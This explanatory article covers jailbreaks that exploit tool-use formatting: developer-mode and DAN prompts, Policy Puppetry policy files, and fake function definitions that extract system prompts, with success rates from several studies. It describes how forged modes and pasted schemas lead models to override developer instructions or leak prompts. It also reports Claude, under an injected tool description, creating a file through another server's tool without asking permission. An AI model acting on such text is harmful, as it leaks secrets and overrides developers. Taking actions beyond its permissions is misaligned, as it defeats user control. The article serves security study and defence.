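# Fake function definitions and developer-mode prompts: jailbreaks that exploit tool-use formatting

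## How does a language model tell instructions, tool definitions and ordinary text apart?

A large language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies train theirs to hold a conversation, refuse certain requests and use tools, which are outside functions such as a web search or a database lookup. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained or instructed to refuse. Many jailbreaks use a story or a plea, but those that exploit tool-use formatting imitate configuration. The attacker may write a notice that a "developer mode" is now on, a page in the style of a policy file, a made-up description of a function, or copies of the markers that separate one party's text from another's. Some attackers want forbidden content. Others want to influence how the model uses its tools, or to see the system prompt, the instructions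 that a provider or application developer places before the conversation and that users usually never see.

Imitating configuration can work because a language model receives its settings and its conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each with a number in the model's vocabulary). That sequence contains the company's rules, the list of tools, the customer's question and the web page that a tool has just fetched. An ordinary program keeps its configuration separate, in files that its users cannot write to.

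### From a list of messages to one stream

Developers send a list of messages, each with a role, the label that says whose text it is. Software then uses a set of rules called a chat template to turn the list into the single stream of tokens the model reads. *Chat templates*, Hugging Face's guide for people who run open models themselves, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence. For example, one setting ends the stream with the tokens that open a reply. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, because nothing has marked the next words as an answer.

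Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One model's template encloses each user message in a pair of markers, while the other's puts a marker naming the speaker before each message. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, so any sense a model has of who is speaking depends on the specific markers it saw in training.

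OpenAI documents in detail the harmony template, which its open-weight gpt-oss models use. Harmony has five roles. The system message contains the model's identity, the date, the reasoning effort level and any built-in tools. The developer message contains the application developer's instructions and the functions the application offers, so it holds what most people call the system prompt. User messages come from the person chatting, assistant messages come from the model, and tool messages contain what a tool returned. According to OpenAI's API reference, developer messages also replace the earlier system messages from the o1 models onward.

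Assistant messages in harmony also have a channel, which separates the answer that users see from the model's reasoning and from most of its function calls. OpenAI warns that text in the reasoning channel does not meet the safety standards of the final answer, so what a model writes can depend on the channel.

Tools also enter the stream as text. A function schema is a structured description of a tool that gives its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. A developer registers a schema by passing it through the API field for tools, and the template writes it into the stream before the user's question. In harmony, the definition goes in a "Tools" section of the developer message, in a notation close to the programming language TypeScript, with each description turned into a comment. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the guide for its commercial models, similarly describes how OpenAI injects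 the functions into the system message and bills for them as input tokens. In Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4*, the tool declarations also come before the user's message, but they have their own markers, as do the model's calls and the results.

A pasted definition is text that looks like a function schema but sits inside an ordinary message. In the harmony format, it can consist of almost exactly the same tokens as a registered definition, but it appears in the user's message instead of the developer's.

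### A function call in four steps

A function call is structured output in which a model names a function and fills in its arguments. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, divide the process into four steps: definition of the function, generation of the arguments, execution, and a final answer based on the result. A bank's chat assistant makes a convenient example. Its developers have written one function, which looks up a balance, and they register this definition:

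```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_balance",
  "description": "Returns the balance of one of the customer's accounts.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account": { "type": "string", "enum": ["current", "savings"] }
    },
    "required": ["account"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

A bank customer asks how much is in her savings account. The middle column below shows how the bank's developers handle the request, and the right-hand column shows how a model with the harmony template reads it.

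| Step | What the bank's software sends or receives | What stands in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | It sends a developer message with the bank's instructions, a user message with the question, and the definition in the tools field | A start marker, the word "system", general settings, an end marker; a start marker, the word "developer", the instructions and the definition as text, an end marker; a start marker, the word "user", the question, an end marker; a start marker and the word "assistant", where the model takes over |
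| Arguments | It receives the name `get_balance` and the arguments `{"account": "savings"}` | The model's continuation: some reasoning, then a message addressed to the function, with the arguments as JSON and a marker that means "call" and stops generation |
| Execution | It looks up the balance, then sends a second request with everything so far plus the result, `{"balance": 1240.50, "currency": "GBP"}` | All the earlier text again, then a message whose header gives the tool's name where a role would stand and whose content is the result |
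| Final answer | It receives a sentence that gives the balance as £1,240.50 | The same sentence, in the channel for text that users see, and a marker that means "finished" |

The model doesn't run anything. It writes a request, which the developer is responsible for handling, according to Hugging Face's *Tool use*. The bank's code can check that the customer owns the account before it looks anything up, and the check works whatever the model has written. The model also never sees the function's code. When a developer passes a Python function to Hugging Face's library, the software extracts only the name, the arguments, their types and the written description. The model therefore picks tools by their descriptions, and if a description is false, nothing else in the definition shows it.

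A tool definition is also partly a data format and partly a set of instructions in plain English, because OpenAI asks developers to use the description field to explain when and how to use the function. This is sensible when a bank writes its own tools, but it becomes a problem when someone else writes them.

The request's settings determine how much freedom the model has in the second step. By default, the model decides whether to call a function. A forced call is an API setting that makes the model call a function instead of answering in words. Wu and colleagues describe how three companies offered this setting in 2024. The GPT and Claude interfaces let a client name the one function that the model had to call. Gemini's let a client require a call and list the permitted functions, which had the same effect if the list had one entry. OpenAI's current guide still lists optional, required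 and single-function calls, and adds a strict mode that makes the arguments fit the schema reliably.

In the basic pattern, the bank's second request sends the whole conversation again, including the model's earlier words, and the model has no separate memory to check it against. A client can insert an assistant message that the model never wrote into that history. Some software also lets a client write the start of the next reply, which the model then continues. Hugging Face describes this practice, called prefilling, as a useful way to get answers in the right format.

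### Reserved tokens

If the markers in the stream were ordinary text, anyone could type them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compares the danger to SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Designers of chat templates addressed the problem with reserved tokens (also called special or control tokens), vocabulary items that exist only to mark boundaries and roles. OpenAI lists seven for harmony. Token 200006 opens a message, token 200008 ends the header and begins the content, and token 200007 closes the message. Two more introduce a channel or a data type, and the last two stop generation, either because the reply is complete or because the model is calling a tool.

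In a sound implementation, only the template can put these marker tokens into the stream. If a user types a marker's written form, the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, splits it into several ordinary tokens. Their numbers differ from the real marker's, even though the two may look identical on screen.

The name of the role has no such protection. In the templates that Edelman and colleagues describe, "user" or "tool" is an ordinary token that counts as a label only because it comes right after a reserved one. A model could still identify the role reliably by finding the last genuine marker that opened a message and reading the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that two layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, could do this.

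A model does not necessarily learn to identify roles by the reserved tokens, though. In ordinary training conversations, short requests come from users and blocks of JSON come from tools, so a model that guesses the role from style, or from anything that resembles a marker, will do almost as well as one that follows the reserved tokens. Unless the training data contain forgeries, nothing in them teaches the model to prefer the reserved tokens. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, every model accepted some text with forged markers as a user's message.

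### The instruction hierarchy

Knowing whose text is whose would settle little if the model then gave everyone's text the same weight. In 2024, by the account of Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, models often did just that. They compared the situation to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to data and functions, so that a sentence on a web page could command a model as effectively as the company that had deployed it. Their proposal was the instruction hierarchy, the trained rule that system and developer instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text in tool results. (How well training of this kind works as a defence is a separate matter.)

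An instruction's rank matters only when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction "aligned" if it fits the goals of the instructions above it, and "misaligned" if it opposes them or is unrelated to them. A user who asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish gives an aligned instruction, and the chatbot should comply. A user who orders it to sell a car for one dollar gives a misaligned instruction, which the model should ignore if it can still do its task and refuse otherwise. A model that never obeyed lower-ranking text would be safer from injection, but it would follow instructions badly, and that is most of what people want it to do. Wallace and colleagues did treat every instruction in tool results as misaligned. They took the same approach to narrow tasks such as summarising a text, where the model should summarise whatever the user inserts. In open-ended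 applications, the model has to judge what a user's instruction means and whether it fits, because no marker in the stream provides that information.

OpenAI has since adopted a finer ranking in harmony, with the system message first, then the developer, the user, the assistant and the tool. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an authority level for each instruction and for each policy in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Some rules can't be overridden by anyone, but others are defaults that users or developers can override, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). For example, if a user asks the model to insult him for fun, it should generally do so despite a default policy against abuse. Because users can change some behaviour just by asking, a message that claims to change a setting could be legitimate, and the model has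 to work out which settings that user is allowed to change.

Harmony ranks five roles, but *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, a June 2026 paper, reports that no published method had trained a model to follow a hierarchy of more than three or four levels.

Training is meant to teach a model to respect roles, but nothing inside the model enforces them. An operating system checks a program's permissions before opening a file, and a program without permission fails however it words the request. A language model has no such check. The same network processes the developer's instruction and the web page's instruction, and which one prevails depends on what the model has learned. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) note in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a model has no user accounts or root access in the usual sense.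 "Privilege" inside a model means its willingness to do things it can do but has learned not to.

Security specialists often make a stronger claim. According to McHugh's *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds that current models only predict the next token and don't inherently distinguish data from instructions, and that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully eliminated. The analysis by Edelman and colleagues suggests that this goes slightly too far. A well-built stream does reliably record who wrote what, but nothing forces the model to use that record. Firm guarantees come from the software around the model: the tokeniser that keeps reserved tokens out of typed text, the API that assigns the roles, and code like the bank's that checks a request before acting on it.

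### Jailbreak and prompt injection

A prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a web page or a tool result, that a model obeys as if it were an instruction from someone entitled to give one. A customer who gets the bank's assistant to write something it should refuse has jailbroken it. A stranger could instead use a prompt injection by sending the customer a small payment with an instruction in the reference line. The assistant reads the line in a tool result and forwards the customer's statements to the stranger. This attack may involve nothing the model would normally refuse, since forwarding statements is a fair request when the customer makes it.

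Injection and jailbreaking often occur together. Brodt and colleagues treat them as successive steps of one attack, in which injection brings the attacker's text into the model's context and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal. If the model would have granted the request anyway, injection alone may be enough. The instruction hierarchy also applies to them differently. Wallace and colleagues observe that jailbreaks often contradict no earlier instruction in the conversation, because the refusal comes from safety training, so there may be no conflict between higher- and lower-ranked instructions to resolve.

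Definitions of "prompt injection" vary, so figures under that label do not all measure the same thing. Wallace and colleagues include both "direct" injections, in which the user types the overriding instruction, and "indirect" ones, which come from third parties. McHugh notes that OWASP, a software-security organisation, classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

### Who controls which part of the stream

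The defences that apply to a made-up function definition depend on who wrote it. A person in a chat window controls only the text of their messages. An API client, meaning someone who writes software that uses the model's programming interface, also controls the schemas, the call settings and the history, and so already has a developer's authority. The remaining defences against this client are the provider's own rules and the model's training.

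Publishers of third-party tools may have no connection to the developer or the user, but once an application registers their tools, their descriptions can appear alongside the developer's own instructions. McHugh counts tool outputs and tool descriptions that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, among the least monitored ways into a model's context. Someone who writes a web page or an email has the lowest rank, but can get text into the context without access to the application if a tool fetches it.

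| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Where the text enters the stream | Intended rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Message text | User messages | Below the developer |
| API client | Function schemas, call settings such as forced calls, and the submitted history | Developer message, tool definitions, and earlier messages in the roles that the API accepts | Developer, below the provider's rules |
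| Publisher of third-party tools | Descriptions and parameters | Tool definitions | The developer's, where the template puts definitions in the developer message |
| Author of a web page or email | Text inside a tool result | Tool messages | Lowest |

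## What is a developer-mode prompt, and does claiming a privileged mode still work?

A chat user controls only the text of their own messages, which rank below the developer's instructions. With a developer-mode prompt, the user tries to raise that rank by telling the model that it is now in a special mode, often one for testing, where the usual rules don't apply. The mode doesn't exist, but the attack succeeds if the model answers as though it did. In 2023, prompts like this worked on most popular chatbots. By 2026, their success varied greatly between models, and an attacker usually needed many tries.

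### From a character to a mode

The developer-mode prompt came after "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which asks ChatGPT to play a character that has escaped OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. The earliest DAN prompt they found dates from 8 January 2023. DAN prompts introduce the character and repeatedly insist that it can do anything. A typical version adds a game in which the character loses points each time it refuses.

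Prompts about a "ChatGPT Developer Mode" appeared a month later. Shen and colleagues grouped their collection by similarity of wording, and these prompts formed one of the 11 main families. Besides claiming the mode, the prompts told the model to drop its earlier instructions and to make up an answer if it didn't have one. The model had learned nothing about such a mode, and the prompts explained this in advance by saying that its training data ended in 2021.

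The prompts also supplied rules. A short example in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the mode its own content policies, which replace OpenAI's. Typical versions then asked for two answers to every question, a normal one and an unrestricted one. This may help the jailbreak because the model still has a second answer to fill in after refusing in the first, but neither study tested the layout separately.

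Prompts in the developer-mode family averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the basic DAN family. At least 40 accounts shared developer-mode prompts between February and November 2023.

### Privilege escalation as a class

In computing, privilege escalation means gaining rights that the system never granted, such as an administrator's. Liu and colleagues borrowed the term when they sorted 78 prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat into three types. "Pretending" prompts put the forbidden question inside a game or a story. "Attention shifting" prompts turn the question into a different task, such as translating a text or predicting a program's output. "Privilege escalation" prompts are meant to lift the restrictions themselves, so that the attacker can ask the question openly.

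Researchers found three patterns of privilege escalation in jailbreak prompts. Some prompts invoke a "sudo mode", named after the Unix command that runs a program with administrator rights. Others appeal to a superior model that has no limits, or act out a jailbreak that has supposedly already happened. "Privilege escalation" is a metaphor here, because a model has no administrator rights to grant and the prompt can only make it more willing to answer.

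Only 14 of the 78 prompts used privilege escalation, while 76 used pretending. One of the two that involved no pretending was a bare request to simulate developer mode. Because the types overlap so much, most prompts that claimed a privilege also gave the model a role to play, which makes it hard to tell how much the claim contributed.

Liu and colleagues tested every prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They repeated each combination five times and judged the replies by hand. Superior-model prompts succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, simulated jailbreaks in 93.5% and sudo mode in 85.0%. The weakest pattern, which disguised the question as a program to run, succeeded in 69.0%.

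These rates are somewhat too high because the models always answered questions about two of the eight prohibited uses, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak. Excluding those two uses lowers the rates to about 91% for superior-model prompts and simulated jailbreaks, and to 80% for sudo mode. The counts also imply that sudo mode and simulated jailbreaks had only two prompts each, which is too few to rank the patterns reliably.

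On GPT-4, the jailbreak prompts succeeded in 74.6% of attempts. (The paper's text gives GPT-4's average as 87.2%, but its counts give that figure for GPT-3.5.) The comparison with plain questions is more informative. For the six uses that OpenAI restricted, GPT-4 answered about 5% of the plain questions and 66% of the same questions inside a jailbreak prompt.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) still lists privilege escalation as one of seven families of jailbreak, and the first entry in that family is claimed "developer" and "sudo" modes. The taxonomy is based partly on 1,364 conversations in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. It also adds a kind of escalation that uses capital letters and other visual cues to make a request look like a command, without claiming any privilege.

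### What the prompts achieved in 2023

In a larger test, Shen and colleagues combined five prompts from each of the 11 main families with 390 questions about prohibited uses, and asked each question five times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the topic was not enough.

| Model | Plain question | Average over the 55 prompts | Best prompt in the developer-mode family |
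|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 98.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 88.4% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 86.4% |

The numbers in the first column are high because the models answered many of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, especially those on political lobbying and legal or financial advice. Dolly, an open model from Databricks, refused hardly anything. The effect of jailbreak prompts is clearer where a model refused most plain questions. GPT-3.5 answered 5% of plain questions about illegal activity, 52% with an average jailbreak prompt and 100% with the best one.

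People wrote most of these prompts for ChatGPT, but they also worked on other companies' models. Their length doesn't seem to explain their success. Liu and colleagues suspected that escalation prompts were stronger because they were complex, but Shen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and success (0.156), which was not statistically significant.

The prompts later became much less effective on GPT-3.5 in their original form. Their average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version and 67.1% on the June version, but 10.3% on the version of 6 November. The best of the 55 prompts had a 47.7% success rate on the November version. That version also refused harmless arithmetic questions when they were placed inside a known jailbreak prompt, so it was apparently reacting to the surrounding prompt. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.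 Light rewording raised the best prompt's success rate to as much as 85.7%.

That safeguard may have detected familiar prompts without resolving whether the model acts on a user's claim that its rules have changed. Jailbreak writers and OpenAI had already been responding to each other in a similar way for months. In tests by Liu and colleagues, version 5.0 of the DAN prompt succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while version 9.0, written less than two weeks later, succeeded in all 200. The researchers thought OpenAI had begun to block the older versions.

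### Claimed modes and real ones

OpenAI's API has a developer role, but it has little in common with the mode in these prompts. A chat user who types the word "developer", or claims to work for OpenAI, still has only a user's authority. An API client can write real developer messages, but those remain subject to OpenAI's rules, which the fake mode supposedly removes.

OpenAI also introduced a real ChatGPT setting called developer mode in September 2025. It lets people connect the chatbot to their own tools through the Model Context Protocol, but it does not suspend the rules on content. People turn it on in the app's settings, and a message in the conversation can't turn it on.

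### Policy Puppetry

In April 2025 HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, published a version of this attack that it named Policy Puppetry (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*). The attack relies on making the message look like a policy file, using a format such as XML, INI or JSON, which programs use for settings and structured data.

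Developer-mode prompts had to invent an explanation for where the new rules came from, but a policy file doesn't need one because such files normally just state what a system may do. The format also gives the attacker a natural place for each thing they want to control. One field can name the model's role, another can list the requests it should accept, and a third can list the replies it must not give, including refusals. Other sections can set the form of the answer or contradict particular lines of the system prompt.

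McCauley and colleagues first showed this on a healthcare chatbot they had built. Its system prompt required it to answer any request for medical advice with a fixed refusal sentence. Their file marked treatment plans as allowed and put the refusal sentence on a list of forbidden text, and the chatbot wrote a treatment plan. This is a failure of the instruction hierarchy, because the file was in a user message and overrode the developer's instructions.

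The exact syntax matters little. According to McCauley and colleagues, the text only has to be something the model can interpret as policy, and they cut one version down to about 200 tokens. Their printed examples contain mismatched and unclosed tags, which an ordinary XML parser would reject. No parser reads the message, so if the format contributes to the attack, it does so by resembling policy files and instructions in the model's training data.

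McCauley and colleagues give roughly that explanation. They attribute the attack to a systemic weakness in how companies train models on instructions and policies, and they expect it to be hard to fix. This is a reasonable guess, but they report no experiment that tests it. The version they call universal combines the policy format with disguised spelling and role-play, written as a scene from a television drama. They don't report results for the same scene without the policy file, so we don't know how much the format contributes to the attack's success.

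They list 21 models from eight providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and mark the technique as effective on all of them. The entry is "Yes" for 18 models and "Yes (with minor adjustments)" for o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which are reasoning models. They give no success rates, number of attempts or criterion for success, so a "Yes" could mean that the prompt works nearly every time or that it worked once.

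The claims went further than this evidence. McCauley and colleagues wrote that anyone with a keyboard could now have complete control over any model, and they recommended HiddenLayer's own monitoring product as part of the solution. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* repeated the company's account without testing it independently. The demonstrations show that many leading models of early 2025 could be fooled this way at least once, which gives security teams reason to care, but they don't show how often the attack worked or whether it worked better than the older prompts.

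### Tests since 2025

The original developer-mode claim still worked on some models in June 2025. 0DIN's disclosure from that month, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Split Mode" Response Requests*, describes a prompt that asks the model to simulate "ChatGPT Developer Mode", includes a story about when the mode was available, and requests both a normal and a developer-mode answer. The disclosure rates the severity as low and lists Llama 3.3, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Grok 2 as affected, even though the prompt names another company's product. 0DIN is a bug-bounty programme that Mozilla founded in 2024, and it sells the details of such prompts to subscribers.

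The best recent figures come from *Beyond the Prompt* (July 2026), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the Liu group of 2023. They reran the "Do Anything Now" collection to compare it with a new attack through function calls. They sent two standard sets of harmful requests, SafeBench-Tiny (50 requests) and JailbreakBench (100), to six commercial models through their APIs. Each range in the table covers the two sets. The last column gives the number of successes divided by the total number of tries.

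| Model | Requests that eventually succeeded | Average tries per request | Share of all tries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98–100% | 7–10 | 10–14% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85–98% | 21–28 | 3–5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66–74% | 20–29 | 2–4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44–62% | 39–46 | 1.0–1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 20–24% | 44–46 | 0.4–0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3–4% | 54 | Below 0.1% |

The gap between the first and last columns comes from repeated tries. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 55 tries per request, each in a fresh conversation, and stopped at the first success. The 2023 test also used 55 prompts, so each try probably used a different prompt. Across the six models, a request took 31 tries on average in one set and 35 in the other. On GPT-5.4, even successful requests took at least 30 tries on average.

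How much protection GPT-5.4 offers therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who copies a single old prompt from a forum will almost certainly fail. But an attacker can easily script the 55 API calls needed to try the whole collection, and will get an answer to about half of these requests.

The repeated tries also make it harder to see how much less effective the prompts have become. In the 2023 test, an average prompt got GPT-4 to answer 54% of questions about illegal activity on a single attempt. The comparable share for GPT-5.4 is between 1 and 2%. The two tests used different questions and judging, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

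Newer models were not always safer, though. GPT-4o complied with 20 to 24% of requests, less than half the rate of its successor GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps OpenAI had trained GPT-4o against prompts that were still popular at the time, but that is speculation.

The success rate also depends on the judge. GPT-5.4-Nano, a small language model, scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a success. The search stopped at the first success, so a harmless reply wrongly scored as harmful settled the request as a success, while a later try could make up for a harmful reply the judge had missed. With up to 55 replies to score for each request, even a small chance of wrongly scoring a harmless reply as harmful could raise the final rate.

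Liu and colleagues checked these results with a separate classifier from HarmBench, another collection of safety tests. It gave rates of 42 to 54% for GPT-5.4 and 98 to 100% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, close to the first judge's figures. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it gave 9 to 14%, about three times the first judge's figures. Claude was still the most resistant of the six models by either measure, but its exact rate is uncertain. Human reviewers from the research team agreed closely with the first judge on three other attacks against Claude, but they did not review replies to the "Do Anything Now" prompts.

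The retest also pools the whole collection, which includes characters, fictional worlds and several other devices alongside developer mode. If the 55 tries corresponded to the 55 prompts of 2023, only five came from the developer-mode family. The results show that old community prompts still work on some models, but not how many of those successes depended on a claimed mode.

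## How can a function definition typed into a message reveal a system prompt?

An attacker can paste a fake function definition into a message and ask the model to call the function with the model's own system prompt as an argument. A developer-mode prompt tells the model that its rules have changed, but this message doesn't need to mention the rules at all. In May 2025, HiddenLayer reported that the method had worked on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and several other models.

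The attack is a form of prompt extraction, which means getting a model to reveal its system prompt or tool definitions. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) defines the term similarly, to cover any secrets, policies or tool wiring in the prompt.

### A real tool with extra parameters

HiddenLayer first connected a real tool to Claude's desktop app through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When an application connects to an outside MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, and the application makes them available to the model. If the model calls one, the application sends the arguments to the server, as Yang, Gao and colleagues explain in *MCPSecBench* (2025). Whoever runs the server therefore receives everything the model writes in those arguments.

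Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, took a tool that added two numbers and gave it extra parameters that the addition didn't use, with names that referred to hidden information. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet called the tool, it filled in these parameters too. Depending on the name, it supplied a list of the tools available on every connected server, the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls, the conversation so far, its reasoning, or its system prompt. Pearcy then added code that sent some of these values to an outside web address, so the tool's publisher could have received the whole conversation from a user who only wanted a sum.

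The list of tools made a further attack possible. Pearcy added an instruction to the addition tool's description. When the user refused to let Claude do the addition, Claude used a tool from a different server to create a file without asking permission.

Claude's answers varied between runs, and Pearcy warned that anyone trying this would need to be persistent and check the results. The system prompt Claude produced closely resembled versions already available online, with some new passages, such as one about the 2024 US presidential election. The resemblance suggests that most of the text was genuine, but it can't show that the copy was complete.

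Tenable, another security company, had less success with the same idea a month earlier. Tenable's *MCP Prompt Injection Not Just for Evil* (2025) describes results ranging from realistic text to "complete hallucination". Tenable points out that a model that doesn't know what belongs in a parameter may make something up. A filled-in argument is therefore not proof of a leak unless someone can compare it with the original. Some models did name other connected tools when Tenable asked about them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

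### The bank assistant

Pearcy's attack works only if someone connects the malicious tool. McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, removed that step by typing the definition into an ordinary chat message. (McCauley was also the first author of the Policy Puppetry study.)

They built an assistant for a fictional bank and wrote its system prompt themselves so they could recognise it if it leaked. The prompt asked for a friendly and professional tone, gave the current user's ID number, and explained when to use the assistant's only tool, a function that checked the user's balance. They registered this function through the API in the normal way and put nothing malicious in it, since developers who did so would only be attacking themselves.

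The attacker sent a user message that defined a second function, supposedly for looking up a username, and told the model to call it. No such function existed. The attacker had given it a parameter for the system prompt, with a short description telling the model to put the entire prompt there.

The model reads the bank's instructions and the genuine balance function before it reaches this message, which contains another definition in a familiar notation. For GPT-4o, McCauley and colleagues copied the TypeScript-like notation that OpenAI uses for registered functions, and for the Qwen models they used the format those models expect. Only the fake definition's position and the role markers around it show that it came from the user.

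The model then fills in the arguments as it would for a genuine function. The system prompt, near the start of the stream, fits the parameter's description, so the model copies it into the JSON as the value of an argument.

### Results by system

| System | Where the researchers tested it | What it revealed | Did it try to call the fake function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bank assistant, through the API | The bank's system prompt and the full definition of the balance function | No, it wrote the call as text in its reply |
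| Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B | Bank assistant, through the API | The system prompt and the function definition | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Bank assistant, through the API | The system prompt | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its own application | Its apparent built-in system prompt | Not reported |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | ChatGPT desktop app | Their apparent built-in system prompts | Not reported |
| Cursor, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 | The Cursor code editor | Its apparent built-in system prompt | Not reported |

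The balance function's definition is especially good evidence of a real leak. The bank's system prompt included the function's name but not its schema. The researchers had passed the schema through the separate field for tools, and OpenAI's software had added it to the stream. GPT-4o would have had trouble guessing the full definition, so it almost certainly copied it.

When testing the commercial applications, McCauley and colleagues added no system prompt or functions of their own. They gave Claude Opus 4 a fake function that added two numbers and also required the model's name, system prompt and reasoning. ChatGPT leaked its system prompt with both the TypeScript-like notation and plain JSON, so the attack didn't depend on an exact copy of OpenAI's internal format.

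McCauley and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and o4-mini "consistently" revealed their full built-in prompts, but they don't report success rates or the number of trials for any system. They had the true prompt only for the bank assistant, so they judged the other prompts to be full without being able to compare them with the originals. Tenable's experience shows why that comparison matters.

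The bank test was also fairly easy in one respect, because its system prompt included an instruction to mention the balance function only when relevant, but no instruction to keep the prompt secret. McCauley and colleagues don't report the result of simply asking for the prompt, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have revealed it anyway.

### Why checking the function's name isn't enough

The fake function never ran, but the system prompt still appeared in GPT-4o's reply. McCauley and colleagues think OpenAI checks function names on its servers and blocks calls to functions that nobody has registered. They infer this from the model's behaviour, but GPT-4o may instead have written an ordinary reply that happened to contain JSON, in which case there was no call to block.

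A name check can't prevent this because the model generates the arguments before the software decides whether to execute the call. By then, the system prompt is already in the output. Blocking execution does protect against Pearcy's attack if it keeps the arguments from reaching the malicious server, but a name check wouldn't block that call because Pearcy's tool was registered. With a pasted definition, the attacker is the user and can read the reply, so nothing needs to run.

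GPT-4o's behaviour may even suit this attacker better than an attempted call, because text in the reply goes straight to the user, whereas a structured call from Qwen or DeepSeek goes to the bank's software first. The user would then see the arguments only if the application displayed them or repeated them in an error message. Developers who reject an unknown function should therefore avoid showing the failed call to the user, and their logs may now contain the system prompt. Preventing the disclosure requires a model that won't write the prompt out, or software that inspects both replies and arguments before releasing them.

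Name checks are still useful, because they stop a model from triggering something the developer never offered. They just address a different problem.

The harm from a leak depends on what the prompt contains. The bank's prompt held little of value besides the user's own ID, but the balance function's definition shows that the model supplies this ID as an argument. A user who knew this could ask for the balance for another ID, and the request might succeed unless the bank's code checks that the customer owns the account. Some real prompts contain more sensitive information. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports access secrets, such as API keys, in 1.6% of leaked prompts.

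A leaked prompt can also help with later attacks. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) describes how HiddenLayer learned from Cursor's leaked prompt which tags marked information about the user. HiddenLayer's researchers then used the same tags to make malicious text in a code repository look more authoritative.

### Why do models fill in the parameter?

McCauley and colleagues blame a fundamental gap in how models interpret function calls, but they ran no experiment to find the cause. Training is a plausible cause, because models that can use tools have learned from many examples in which the right response to a function definition and a request is a complete set of arguments. Marking a parameter as required may strengthen the tendency to fill it in, since a call without it would be invalid.

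Any such pull from a pasted definition must come from the model's training. An API can enforce a registered function's schema with constrained decoding, in which software removes every next token that would break the schema. That software doesn't treat a definition in a user's message as a schema, so GPT-4o could leave the parameter empty or refuse.

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed explanation, a "mode gap", in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*: models that refuse to reveal their system prompt in conversation may reveal it more readily when they write function arguments. They tested this on six coding agents (assistants that can edit files and run commands), using a registered tool that had a parameter for the system prompt. The agents were Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae.

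Xie and colleagues list five conditions for the leak. The secret must be in the model's context, the attacker must be able to influence a tool's definition, and a required field must have room for useful text. The attacker must also be able to see the arguments, and no filter can remove them first. A user who pastes the definition into a chat can easily meet two of these conditions, because they write the definition and can read any JSON in the reply.

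The researchers first ran simulations, giving five models known system prompts from a public collection of leaked ones. The tool's output averaged 0.89 to 0.96 for similarity in meaning to the original prompts, depending on the agent, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the nine other extraction methods scored above 0.69. The wording matched less well, with an average edit distance of 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 means identical text.

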